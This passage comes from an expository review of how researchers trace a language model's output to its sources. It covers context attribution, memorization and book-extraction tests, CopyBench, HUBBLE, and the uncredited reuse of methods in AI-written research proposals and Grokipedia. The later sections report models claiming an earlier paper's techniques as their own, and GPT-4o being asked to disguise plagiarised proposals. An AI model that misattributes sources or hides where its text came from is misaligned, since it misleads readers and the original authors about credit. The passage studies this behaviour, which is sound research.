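Removing sources one by one requires a model run for each, which is easy for three press notes but takes a lot of compute for every sentence of a long prompt. ContextCite instead removes random halves of the context and fits a simple additive model to the results, with most weights forced to zero because a statement usually depends on few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the model's response to removals is sufficiently stable, the number of runs need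 depend only on the desired accuracy, not on the length of the prompt. The paper tests this on a small retrieval task.

### When another source holds the same fact

Leaving a *Gazette* rewrite in the prompt makes both leave-one-out and a comparison of new answers misleading. In leave-one-out, removing only the note or only the rewrite produces a drop close to zero, so the answer seems to depend on neither.

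Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often models can still answer from another copy of a fact in long documents such as financial reports, where a chart and a sentence may give the same figure. They took questions that four models had answered correctly and hid the place where the annotators had found the fact. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct after that but became wrong once the researchers hid every copy. Yuan and colleagues separate three questions. Removing one passage tests whether that passage was necessary, and removing every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact, but neither test can show which copy the model used.

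*Shapley values*, a method from game theory, instead split credit between copies by averaging each source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. If the note and the *Gazette* story each raise the log-probability by 10 nats alone, and also by 10 together, each gets 5. One account then looks like two sources of equal weight. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) cautions that the calculation is feasible only for a few documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by splitting the answer into key points and having a language model score how well each source supports each one. These scores share the weakness of coverage, because a source can support a point without having been used to write it.

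Changing a fact in a model's sources can reveal more about whether the model used them than deleting the fact. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a date with a false one throughout the passages given to a model and asked the question again. A model that gives the false date used the passages, and one that gives the original date answered from memory. Across six small and medium-sized models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable answers came from memory. Leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time, was poor at identifying these answers, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 where guessing scores 0.5.

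When dates in the source were shifted by two to five years, a model with about seven billion parameters still answered from memory in 4.6% of cases. When they were shifted by more than a century, it did so in 16.3%. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, pointed out the conflict and disputed the source in about a quarter of all cases. False values used in such tests should therefore be plausible.

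For Eastmere, an operator could change the closure to thirteen weeks in the council's note and nine weeks in the *Gazette* story, leaving everything else alone. An answer with "three months" would then point to the note, and one with "two months" to the *Gazette*. Deleting sources could not establish this. The conflict might change how the model chooses, so the operator should swap the two figures and repeat the test. Like all such tests, this one examines new answers, and the original answer may have been produced differently.

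### Many names, one origin

All these methods count documents, which may not be independent accounts. Suppose the *Gazette* reworded the council's note but left out the cost, and the radio station reworded it but left out the buses. Neither rewrite alone covers every claim in an answer built from both, so the answer has a dispersion above zero and looks like a synthesis, even though everything in it came from the council. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) lists both this pattern, in which several sources copy from one, and copying through intermediaries.

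Even a more sophisticated count of outlets does not show whether they all relied on one source. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) computes an "effective number" of news outlets for search tools and chatbots. For every pair of responses, it divides the number of outlets they share by the product of the two list lengths, then averages the results and takes the inverse. If two responses list four outlets each and share two, the value is 2/16 and the effective number is 8. This is a sensible measure of how often a system returns to the same outlets, but the number would still be 8 if every outlet had reprinted the same council note.

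The loss can be estimated when reports are related but not identical. A standard formula treats n reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ as carrying the same information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent reports. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 therefore carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Ten faithful rewordings of one note repeat all of its errors, so together they count as one report. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the point to teams of AI agents, where three agents that share a model family, a search collection or a tool may supply much less information than three independent ones.

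Metales and colleagues, who found that models often treat copied news as confirmation, also tested whether the outlets' names matter. When three identical reports carried the same outlet's name instead of three different names, the share of false claims that Llama 3.2 accepted fell from 71% to zero, and phi4's share fell from 90% to 62%. A publisher that owns several outlets could therefore make one story look well supported.

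The remedy is to group texts by origin before counting them. In a simulation, Metales and colleagues gave a learning system a stream of true and false claims, in which each false claim had an original report and ten copies. Accepting any claim that appeared in three reports let in every false claim and only a quarter of the true ones. Requiring reports from two groups that a copy detector classified as separate still let in 57% of the false claims. The detector caught 92% of copies, but the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and a single missed copy is counted as a second source.

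Showing a language model one report from each group and letting it judge the claim worked better. Across four judges, this cut the share of copied lies accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points and lowered the share of truths accepted by at most 4.2 points. The method failed on reworded copies until the researchers added their test for names and figures absent from the earlier report. They then ran both detectors on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. With phi4 as judge, grouping lowered the share of lies accepted from around 60% to 9% for copies, 14% for rewordings and 34% for rewordings with invented details.

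An investigator can likewise merge the *Gazette*, the radio station and the council into one source before computing coverage, exclusive claims or removal effects for a single answer. For the answer built from two rewrites, coverage then reaches 1.0 with the first source and dispersion falls to zero. Grouping fails when outlets agree on a false story without copying each other's text, and Metales and colleagues have no defence against this.

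## What do memorization tests reveal about close paraphrase?

A memorization test starts with a text that was, or probably was, in a model's training data and checks whether the model can reproduce it, whereas the methods in the earlier sections start with an output and look for its source. A model can score low on such a test and still closely paraphrase the text, because most of these tests count only the original wording, and a close paraphrase keeps little of it.

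### Continuing a training passage

The most common test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a training text. The passage counts as memorized if the model continues with exactly the other 50 tokens, about 38 words. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard metric in research and in the reports developers publish with new models.

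In its simplest form the test has a yes-or-no result, because the model always picks the most probable next token. Models in real use choose at random among the likely tokens, so the same opening can lead to different continuations. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that the model writes the exact continuation, by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

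The negative logarithm of this product is the description length that Guo and colleagues use in their source-conditioned score. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorized if p is at least 0.1%, meaning the model would write it word for word at least about once in 1,000 attempts. Text that a model has not memorized is unlikely to meet this threshold. Even if each of 50 tokens had a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

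They applied the test to 200 books and 14 models with public weights. They started a new passage every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, so an average over many books would have hidden the clearest exception, Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely.

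The same calculation shows how the test can miss paraphrase. Suppose a model always reproduces a passage word for word except at ten places, where it is equally likely to write the original word or a synonym. It would then produce the exact original only once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts on average. That rate is just below the threshold, so the test would record no memorization even though every attempt repeats the passage's full content.

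ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts contain in the same order, so it can still match a passage after some changes. In CopyBench, Chen and colleagues gave models 200 words from a novel and compared the continuation with the novel's next 50 words, counting a score above 0.8 as literal copying. They reported the share of continuations above this threshold instead of the average score because most continuations scored low and a few scored very high.

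By this threshold, the near copy of the Eastmere note, which scores 0.96, and the version with five synonyms would both count as literal copying. The close paraphrase, which scores 0.30, would fall far below the threshold.

### How much of a whole book?

A test on 38 or 50 words cannot show how much of a long work a model reproduces. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, compared long outputs from four commercial models with complete novels. Their matching procedure resembles the seed-and-extend method for finding reused passages:

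1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then search again in the unmatched text on either side of it. This produces a list of identical blocks that come in the same order in both texts.
2. Join neighbouring blocks if no more than two unmatched words separate them in either text and the two gaps differ by at most one word. Discard any block with fewer than 20 matching words.
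3. Join the surviving blocks again, this time allowing gaps of up to ten words that differ by at most three. Discard any block with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Add up the matching words in the remaining blocks and divide by the number of words in the book.

Ahmed and colleagues call the result *near-verbatim recall*. Like containment, it measures how much of the book appears in the output, but it ignores short matches. Words inside the gaps don't count, and a passage that the model repeats counts only once.

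The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from one run and the settings differed between models. Recall was 10% or less for most of the other novels, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of four books. A low recall can still mean a lot of text. The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% for Grok 3 on the much longer *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700. As a control, the researchers included a novel published at the end of July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and as expected they recovered none of it.

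Ahmed and colleagues deliberately made the method strict so that whatever it counts is almost certainly memorized text. This strictness creates a sharp cut-off between light and heavier editing. Suppose a model reproduces a 300-word press release but changes every fifteenth word. Step 2 joins the 14-word blocks, because only one word separates them, and recall is 280 out of 300, or 93%. If the model instead changes three words in a row out of every fifteen, each gap is one word too long for step 2, and the remaining 12-word blocks are too short to keep. Recall then drops to zero, although 80% of the words are unchanged. The Eastmere note has only 40 words, so it would score zero even if a model copied it perfectly.

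The researchers also found that when text from any of the four models did not match the book, it often repeated the plot, themes and character names. GPT-4.1's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was exactly zero, yet it told much the same opening scene in different words. In GPT-4.1's version, a pale shape moves between the trees, a tall, gaunt figure steps out, and the young Ser Waymar fights while Will looks on.

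Ahmed and colleagues picked their two examples at random from the output and searched the novel for fragments of them to make sure they were not copies. They did not measure how common such text was, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. The unmatched text also includes repeated passages and passages copied out of order, which the procedure does not count toward recall. A recall of zero is therefore consistent with both an original story and a close retelling.

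### Counting events and characters

CopyBench also tests for retelling. Chen and colleagues gave a model a story opening taken from an event in a well-known novel and asked it to write an original story. They used 118 novels still in copyright, each with a plot summary in the CliffsNotes series of study guides. GPT-4 turned each summary into a list of events, 19 on average, and a smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, checked which of them occurred in the new story. A program searched the story for the names of the novel's characters, nine on average, ignoring names already in the opening. A story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if it contained more than three.

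To check the counts, the researchers gave people a sample of the stories with the lists and asked them to mark which events and characters appeared.

| Automatic check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Characters | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The character count is reliable, but the annotators judged 32% of the events the program reported to be absent. The program also missed 13% of the events the annotators found, so overall it reported roughly 28% more events than they did (0.87 / 0.68 = 1.28). The published rates of event copying are therefore probably a little too high.

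The next table gives the share of tests in which each model copied. All of these models are old, so the pattern is more interesting than the rates.

| Model | Literal copying | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
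| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The smaller Llama 3 almost never copied a novel's wording, but it reused more than five of the novel's events in about 2.3% of stories. GPT-4 Turbo copied wording less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo but reused events and characters more often, which a test of wording alone would have missed.

Comparing the columns would be misleading, because the literal test used 16 books and the story test 118, and each column has its own threshold. The rates also lack a baseline from a model trained without the novels. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 is a rough substitute. Its stories were almost as fluent as those of the largest Llama 3 (2.9 against 3.2 on a five-point scale), but only about four of its 1,770 stories passed the event threshold. If ordinary storytelling conventions produced most of the overlap, its rate should have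 been higher.

Passing the event threshold is much weaker evidence than a close paraphrase would be. A story can pass with six of 19 events, which is under a third of the plot, and the count ignores the order of events and nearly all the detail. Chen and colleagues measured whether a model retells parts of a story, so some of the stories they counted may follow the novel only loosely.

Other researchers have sorted reuse by how much of the original text it keeps. Chen and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues (separate from PlagBench) that looked for paraphrases and reused ideas in model output as well as verbatim copying. It treated paraphrases and reused ideas as plagiarism, not copyright infringement. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, describe a similar division by Zeng and colleagues for models given extra training on new documents.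 A model with *idea memorization* reveals information from the rest of a training passage without its wording, for example by condensing it. On this scale, a single sentence saying that rust will shut an Eastmere bridge in the spring would reuse an idea, while the close paraphrase of the note also keeps the detail.

### Two wordings of one sentence

All these tests need the model to write something. Researchers can also measure what a model learned from the probabilities it gives to text it did not write. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to test whether models learn the particular wording of a sentence. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, many of them from news articles, and inserted one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data of new models. For Eastmere, the pair might be "The council will close the bridge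 on 3 March" and "The bridge will shut from 3 March, the council says".

After training, the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two versions. A model that had learned nothing about the wording would give the inserted version the higher probability half the time. The models did so more than half the time after as few as four repetitions.

The design rules out other explanations unusually well. A model might favour one sentence because it is simpler, but the sentence to insert was chosen at random, so the simpler one was equally likely to be left out. Before inserting anything, Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the test material. They also trained matching models on the same data without the insertions. The preference must therefore come from the inserted sentences.

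A preference for one wording does not mean that the model would write it. A separate test on Wikipedia passages measured both the probability of each passage and whether the model could continue it exactly. With the larger model and the smaller training collection, four repetitions made a passage significantly more probable, but exact continuation showed no difference until 16 repetitions. Between 4 and 16 repetitions, the model had learned something about the text that a test of exact continuation would miss.

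Their experiment with reworded biographies is closer to the Eastmere problem. The team invented people with details such as a birthplace, a university, an occupation and an email address. For one set of models, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a different version of the biography for each repetition, and a program checked that every fact was still there. These models had no fixed text to memorize, but the larger one still learned the facts. Given a list of possible answers and every detail but one, it chose the missing detail correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on identical copies. Given only the person's name, it did better than the model trained on identical copies, provided the number of repetitions was high.

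If that result extends to ordinary web text, ten rewrites of the council's note could teach a model the council's account at least as well as ten reprints. A prefix test based on the original note would find little, because the note's own wording would be only one of many in the training data. But the biographies followed a simple template, and rewording did not help with exam questions, where models trained on reworded versions did no better than chance on the originals.

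Four repetitions would probably leave a much weaker trace in a commercial model. Wei and colleagues trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and the same number of repetitions left a weaker trace in the larger collection. The developers of Llama 3 used about 15 trillion tokens. However, larger models memorize more, so the threshold for a commercial model is unknown. Text that the researchers inserted only during the first quarter of training had left no measurable memory by the end. A model can therefore fail every memorization test on a document that was in its training data.

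It is hard even to tell whether a rare text was in the training data. One method is to use the probability the model gives a passage. For the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, this method distinguished inserted passages from little-known books from others with a score of 0.54 after one insertion, where guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.73 after 16 insertions and above 0.99 after 64. A council note reprinted by five local websites is nearer the bottom of this range.

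### Blocking exact copies

Developers can stop a model from repeating protected text with *MemFree decoding*, which Chen and colleagues tested. It rejects any token that would complete an n-gram found in a collection of that text, so the model has to choose another. The table compares its effect on the largest Llama 3 model with the effects of a system prompt telling the model not to copy existing works and of using the developer's instruction-tuned version.

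| Version | Literal copying | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Prompt against copying | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| N-gram filter | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The filter removed nearly all the literal copying and left the retelling as it was. The same happened with the largest Llama 2, where literal copying fell from 2.4% to 0.3% while character copying went from 10.3% to 10.9%. One would expect this, because the filter blocks sequences of words, and a model that retains the plot can describe it in other words. The filtered model also answered questions about the books exactly as well as before. A filter of this kind might turn some near copies into paraphrases, since the token that replaces a blocked one will often be a synonym, but CopyBench does not test for that.

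Training models to follow instructions had mixed effects on copying. It lowered the rates of literal, event and character copying for the largest Llama 3. For Mixtral 8x7B, it cut literal copying from 1.0% to 0.1% and character copying from 6.9% to 2.9%, but raised event copying from 1.3% to 2.0%. The developers of these two models did not publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training caused these changes.

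In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues reduced memorization by *steering*, which means changing a model's internal activations while it writes. They made the change only at positions where the activations suggested that the model was about to recite. They tested a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at several steering strengths. The third column below counts outputs that were not exact copies but had an embedding similarity above 0.8 to the original. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

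| Strength of correction | Exact copies | Similar but not exact | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 30.7% | 84.2% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 35.6% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 29.9% | 44.0% |
| 30 | 4.6% | 19.8% | 24.4% |

With the weakest correction, exact copies fell by more than half, or 28.7 percentage points, while similar outputs rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. The "similar" category excludes exact copies, so an exact copy with one word changed moves into it, and the rise doesn't show that copying turned into paraphrase. Similar outputs rose by only 4.9 points, so most of the difference went to outputs that no longer resembled the original enough to count as similar.

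The measure also cannot distinguish a reworded passage from a reasonable continuation on the same subject. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the scores with those of a model that was not trained on the passages, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. In a separate test with a looser similarity threshold, steering reduced exact copies from 46.1% to 8.9% and approximate copies from 42.2% to 34.1%. The fall in exact copies overstates the reduction in reuse. CopyBench gives better evidence that blocking exact wording can leave the content intact, though only for famous novels.

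### Starting from the source or from the output

Reuse detection and memorization tests answer different questions, and the differences matter most when the copying is a paraphrase.

| | Memorization tests | Reuse detection |
|---|---|---|
| Is the source known? | Yes, the tester chooses it | Often not, so the software has to search |
| Does the tester provoke copying? | Usually, with text from the source | No, the output already exists |
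| Is there a model that never saw the text? | Seldom, though Wei and colleagues trained some | Seldom, but an operator can withhold a fetched page |
| Do other sources come into it? | Hardly ever | Sometimes, by comparing what each source covers |

Testers choose books that they expect a model to have memorized, so a result for *Harry Potter*, good or bad, is weak evidence about a press note. The tests also cover only what a model learned in training, so their scores don't apply to pages that a search tool fetches.

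The largest Llama 3 produced a near copy of the next 50 words for 10.5% of prompts containing 200 words from a popular novel. Few people use a model this way, so the rate doesn't estimate how often the model copies in ordinary use. It is also not an upper limit on what the model has memorized. Wei and colleagues call their results lower bounds because another prompt might bring out more. Reuse detection avoids the problem of unusual prompts by examining outputs that people received, but it can't show what the model might have written instead.

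**A model that never saw the text.** A model can continue a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by scoring each token with a second model that has had less exposure to the text:

difference = log p(token, tested model) − log p(token, reference model)

The calculation has the same form as the gain per token in Guo and colleagues' method, with a second model in place of a second context. In their example, the training data contains Alice's phone number. Both models give the word "is" a high probability after "phone number", so the difference is close to zero, but only the model trained on the number gives its digits a high probability.

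In their experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the reference model. In a small test, three reference models that had not been trained on the texts separated memorized sequences from others perfectly. A copy of the tested model with random noise added, which had seen all the same training data, scored 0.58, barely better than guessing. At a threshold that caught 90% of memorized sequences, the tested model's confidence alone falsely flagged 16.5% of predictable texts it had not seen, while the difference between the two models' confidence flagged none.

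An older model can serve as the reference when the document is recent. A model whose training data ended before the January inspection cannot have learned about the rust in the Mill Street bridge. If the older model predicts a sentence about the closure as well as a newer model does, the newer model's prediction is not evidence that it memorized the note.

Chen and colleagues took their events from study guides. A model could have learned the same events from those guides, or from reviews, film scripts and fan sites, even if the novel was never in its training data. A story that repeats six of the events is evidence that the model learned the plot, but much weaker evidence that it used the book. Long near-verbatim blocks are stronger evidence that it used the book, because few texts other than pirated copies contain thousands of consecutive words from a novel.

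A close paraphrase of a news item has neither long blocks of copied text nor an invented plot. To find out which local account of the Eastmere closure a model had learned, a tester would have to ask about the bridge without quoting any of the accounts, check the answer for details found in only one of them, and repeat the question with an older model. CopyBench and the Hubble experiments each include part of such a test. CopyBench checks for more than matching wording, and Hubble includes models that were not trained on the text, but neither compares rival sources.

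## How often do language models closely paraphrase one source in practice?

Researchers asked models to write most of the paraphrases in the tests so far. How often models closely paraphrase a source unasked is much less certain. The most direct estimate comes from *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), in which 13 experts looked for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. About one in seven documents followed the method of one or two earlier papers point by point without crediting them.

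### Fifty research documents

Thirty-six of the documents were new proposals on 12 topics in language technology. Gupta and Pruthi generated them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the published code of Chenglei Si and colleagues, who had earlier found that people rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. The code makes the model look up papers, draft hundreds of ideas, expand the best into proposals and rank them in a tournament. It then compares each proposal with the ten most similar papers it finds and discards near matches, which removes only about 1% of proposals. The 36 proposals had therefore passed an automatic check for copying before the experts saw them.

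The other 14 documents were showcase examples that their makers had chosen to publish. Four came from Si and colleagues and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers.

For the new proposals, experts picked three out of five on a subject they knew well, searched for earlier papers that matched, and scored each proposal from 1 to 5. When an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply. The last column counts the documents on which those authors replied.

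| Score | Meaning | All documents | Source's authors replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches methods in one or two closely related papers, one to one | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | A large part of the method mixes two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match with a small set of papers | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

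Gupta and Pruthi count a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism. By that standard, 12 of their 50 documents (24%) are confirmed plagiarism, or 18 (36%) including cases whose source authors they couldn't reach. But a score of 4 means an uncredited mixture, so the 5s are a better count of close paraphrase of a single source, although even a 5 allows for two sources. The 5s make up 14% of the documents counting only confirmed cases, and 18% including unconfirmed ones. With only 50 documents, the true rate behind the 14% could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%.

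The source authors commented on 18 documents, and six of these ended up with a score of 3 or 2, so about a third of the accusations they checked did not hold up. If the same share of the unanswered accusations were wrong, the 36% figure would fall to 32%.

Gupta and Pruthi had told the experts to expect plagiarism, and the instructions suggested thinking "I am suspicious of LLMs being able to generate novel research". They acknowledge that this could raise scores, but they think their figure is a lower bound because the experts had little time to search. A bigger problem is that the experts received no human-written proposals. Doctoral students also reinvent and borrow methods, and an equally suspicious search might find sources for some of their proposals. Without that comparison, the 24% doesn't show that models do this more than people.

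### New names for an old method

One showcase proposal from Si and colleagues, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", scored a 5. Its source was a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun on measuring how uncertain a language model is, and those authors agreed. Each step of the proposed method has a counterpart in their paper. For example, the proposal calls their "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items in a network is connected, a "resonance graph". Only the name is new, because a graph with weighted links holds the same information as a table of those weights.

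Expert reviewers had already read this proposal for the earlier study and missed the connection. They were scoring novelty and feasibility, and nobody had asked them to look for a source.

Gupta and Pruthi's second case is less clear-cut. The AI Scientist wrote a paper, "DualDiff", on blending the outputs of two diffusion models (networks that generate data by removing noise step by step) using learned weights. Gupta and Pruthi trace the weighting mechanism to one earlier paper, whose authors confirmed the match, and the use of two resolutions to another. The system ran 20 rounds of literature search but did not cite the main source.

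Both cases paraphrase a method. The experts did not check whether the documents made their points in the source's order or kept its details, and the code's fixed headings (problem, motivation, method) would set much of the order anyway. A one-to-one match of methods is therefore a looser standard than the one the Eastmere paraphrase meets. A model may also have arrived at a known method without using the paper, since simple ideas occur to many people.

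### Could software have caught them?

Twelve confirmed cases are too few to test detectors on, so Gupta and Pruthi created more. They gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 480 papers, one paper at a time, and asked it to write a proposal from each that kept the scientific content but would be very hard to trace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the same request. They then tested several ways of detecting that the proposals were paraphrased.

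| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model receives the proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and compares what it finds | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Model relies on memory alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o probably scored better from memory because it wrote the proposals. The gap between the first two rows comes mostly from how often each model's searches found the source. Assuming the models judged equally well whenever the source turned up, Claude's searches found it about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%.

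Gupta and Pruthi tried two other tools on a smaller set of 36 proposals. Neither Turnitin, a commercial text-matching service, nor OpenScholar, an academic search system with 45 million papers, caught any of them. Zero out of 36 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%. On the documents that the experts had caught, OpenScholar suggested the real source once and Turnitin never did.

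All 480 proposals were plagiarised, so these percentages measure recall, and the test gives no false positive rate. Gupta and Pruthi argue that the test is easier than detecting plagiarism in practice because each proposal has a single source. But it is harder in one respect, because GPT-4o was trying to hide the source and a model writing an ordinary proposal presumably isn't.

GPT-4o did not always disguise its source well. In one proposal, it renamed every component of a paper on training models to read longer texts but kept the paper's figures: training at 30% of the target length, an 85% reduction in computation, and one day on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Claude found the paper and cited those figures in its verdict.

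Search has probably improved since then, judging by the winner of the 2026 contest that Greiner-Petter and colleagues ran. However, that contest used only texts that still contained traces of their sources.

### Newer models

The models in this study date from 2024, and there seems to be no direct repeat with current ones. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) is more optimistic. Its six experts gave plans from newer multi-step systems novelty scores of up to 4 out of 5, depending on the field. But they rated novelty without checking for plagiarism, and the reviewers of the "resonance" proposal missed its source for the same reason. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) takes the opposite view, that models trained on scientific papers will repeat the papers' ideas and proofs in new words and without attribution. At the level of ideas,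 however, this is an expectation and not a measured rate.

The closest follow-up tested whether models credit a source they have been given. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose research ideas whose central technique an earlier paper had already established, and gave models from three families (Qwen, GLM and Kimi) an excerpt from that paper while they wrote a proposal. The models recognised that the paper was relevant in 137 of 175 usable proposals, but correctly credited it with the technique in only 61. In 71 proposals, including some of those 61, they claimed a further feature as their own contribution, and 37 of those features were in the same paper.

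Du and colleagues chose ideas that were already published, so their figures don't measure how often models arrive at such ideas on their own. The figures do show that retrieving the source is a weak safeguard. A model asked to revise faulty proposals with the earlier paper available fixed 39% of them, while a procedure that checked each claimed contribution against the paper before editing fixed 72%.

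### An encyclopedia rewritten from an encyclopedia

Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025, offers a far larger sample, with Wikipedia as the obvious candidate source. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles within three days and compared them with the Wikipedia articles of the same title. They split both versions into overlapping 250-token chunks, embedded each chunk, and averaged the cosine similarities over the article. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business linked to Wikipedia, but the study was independent of it.

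| Grokipedia articles | Average similarity to Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| With a notice saying that Grokipedia adapted the text from Wikipedia | 0.90 |
| Without the notice | 0.77 |
| On topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial | 0.73 |
| On other topics | 0.82 |

The notice appears on 56% of the articles. For those, xAI itself names the source, which is much better evidence of derivation than the similarity scores. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared Grokipedia only with Wikipedia, so their results don't show how high two independently written encyclopedia articles on the same subject would score. With other embedding models, independent news reports of the same event can score just as high.

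For the articles without the notice, some of the best evidence of copying is a repeated grammatical error. Wikipedia's entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India contains the phrase "Commissioned on 1996", and Grokipedia's entry repeats it and the surrounding sentences without attribution. Similarity to Wikipedia tends to be highest at the start of an article and to fall steadily after that. Grokipedia's articles are usually longer than Wikipedia's, so a reworded opening may be followed by a lot of added material.

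Grokipedia's political articles differ most from Wikipedia's. Of 2,056 articles on controversial topics, 93% lack the notice, and articles on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament also have average scores below 0.8. Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States begins with the history of partisan newspapers, while Grokipedia's begins with a "left-liberal slant" in the mainstream press. Triedman and Mantzarlis caution that their scores can miss smaller changes of this kind.

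*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) examines what predicts rewriting. Articles with many references and articles where editors had recently been undoing one another's changes were the most likely to lose the notice, while heavily read articles were more likely to keep it. The paper treats every article with the notice as an unchanged copy. This overstates the copying, because many of these pages have a public log of edits made by xAI's model.

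They also mapped who does what to whom in articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found that the two encyclopedias' maps were largely the same. Close paraphrase would produce that result, but so would independent, accurate accounts of the same war.

Estimates of the derivative share depend on how researchers define "derivative." *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) reports that Mohammadi and Yasseri found that about a third of the entries they compared closely resemble Wikipedia's and that the rest are substantially rewritten. It adds that more recent versions seem to rely less on Wikipedia's text, although its own comparison, from September 2026, measured citations and not wording.

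Those citations are a poor guide to where the text came from. In Grokipedia's launch version, about one in 100,000 citations linked to Wikipedia or its sister sites. An article taken from Wikipedia would cite dozens of newspapers and journals but hardly ever Wikipedia itself.

### Fourteen pages for one answer

AI search tools show their sources, and the number of links varies widely. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to five of these tools in September 2025. They also asked each tool for the capitals of 249 countries and territories.

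| System | Average pages per answer | Average pages for a capital city |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, free to decide whether to search | under 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Search | 4 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search | 9 | 4.5 |
| Google AI Overviews | 9 | 5.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 14 | 8.7 |

GPT-4o named every capital correctly without opening a page. The nearly nine pages behind each of Sonar's answers probably added very little, since the model almost certainly knew the capital already and any one page would have been enough. Google's system gave two pages or fewer for 15% of its answers, mostly to short factual questions, and more than 30 for about 2%, mostly to open-ended questions such as which jobs AI will replace.

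A count of links therefore says how widely a system searched. To find out what the pages contributed, someone has to read them against the answer, and Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, did this by machine for GPT-4o-mini with web search and for Google AI Overviews, on 1,100 queries each:

1. They split each answer into single factual claims, about 16 on average.
2. They downloaded the text of the cited pages and cut it into blocks of about 100 words.
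3. A trained model estimated the probability that each block supports each claim, and they kept the highest figure for each page and claim.
4. They averaged these figures to get one support score per page, and measured how far the scores of an answer's pages lie from their common average.

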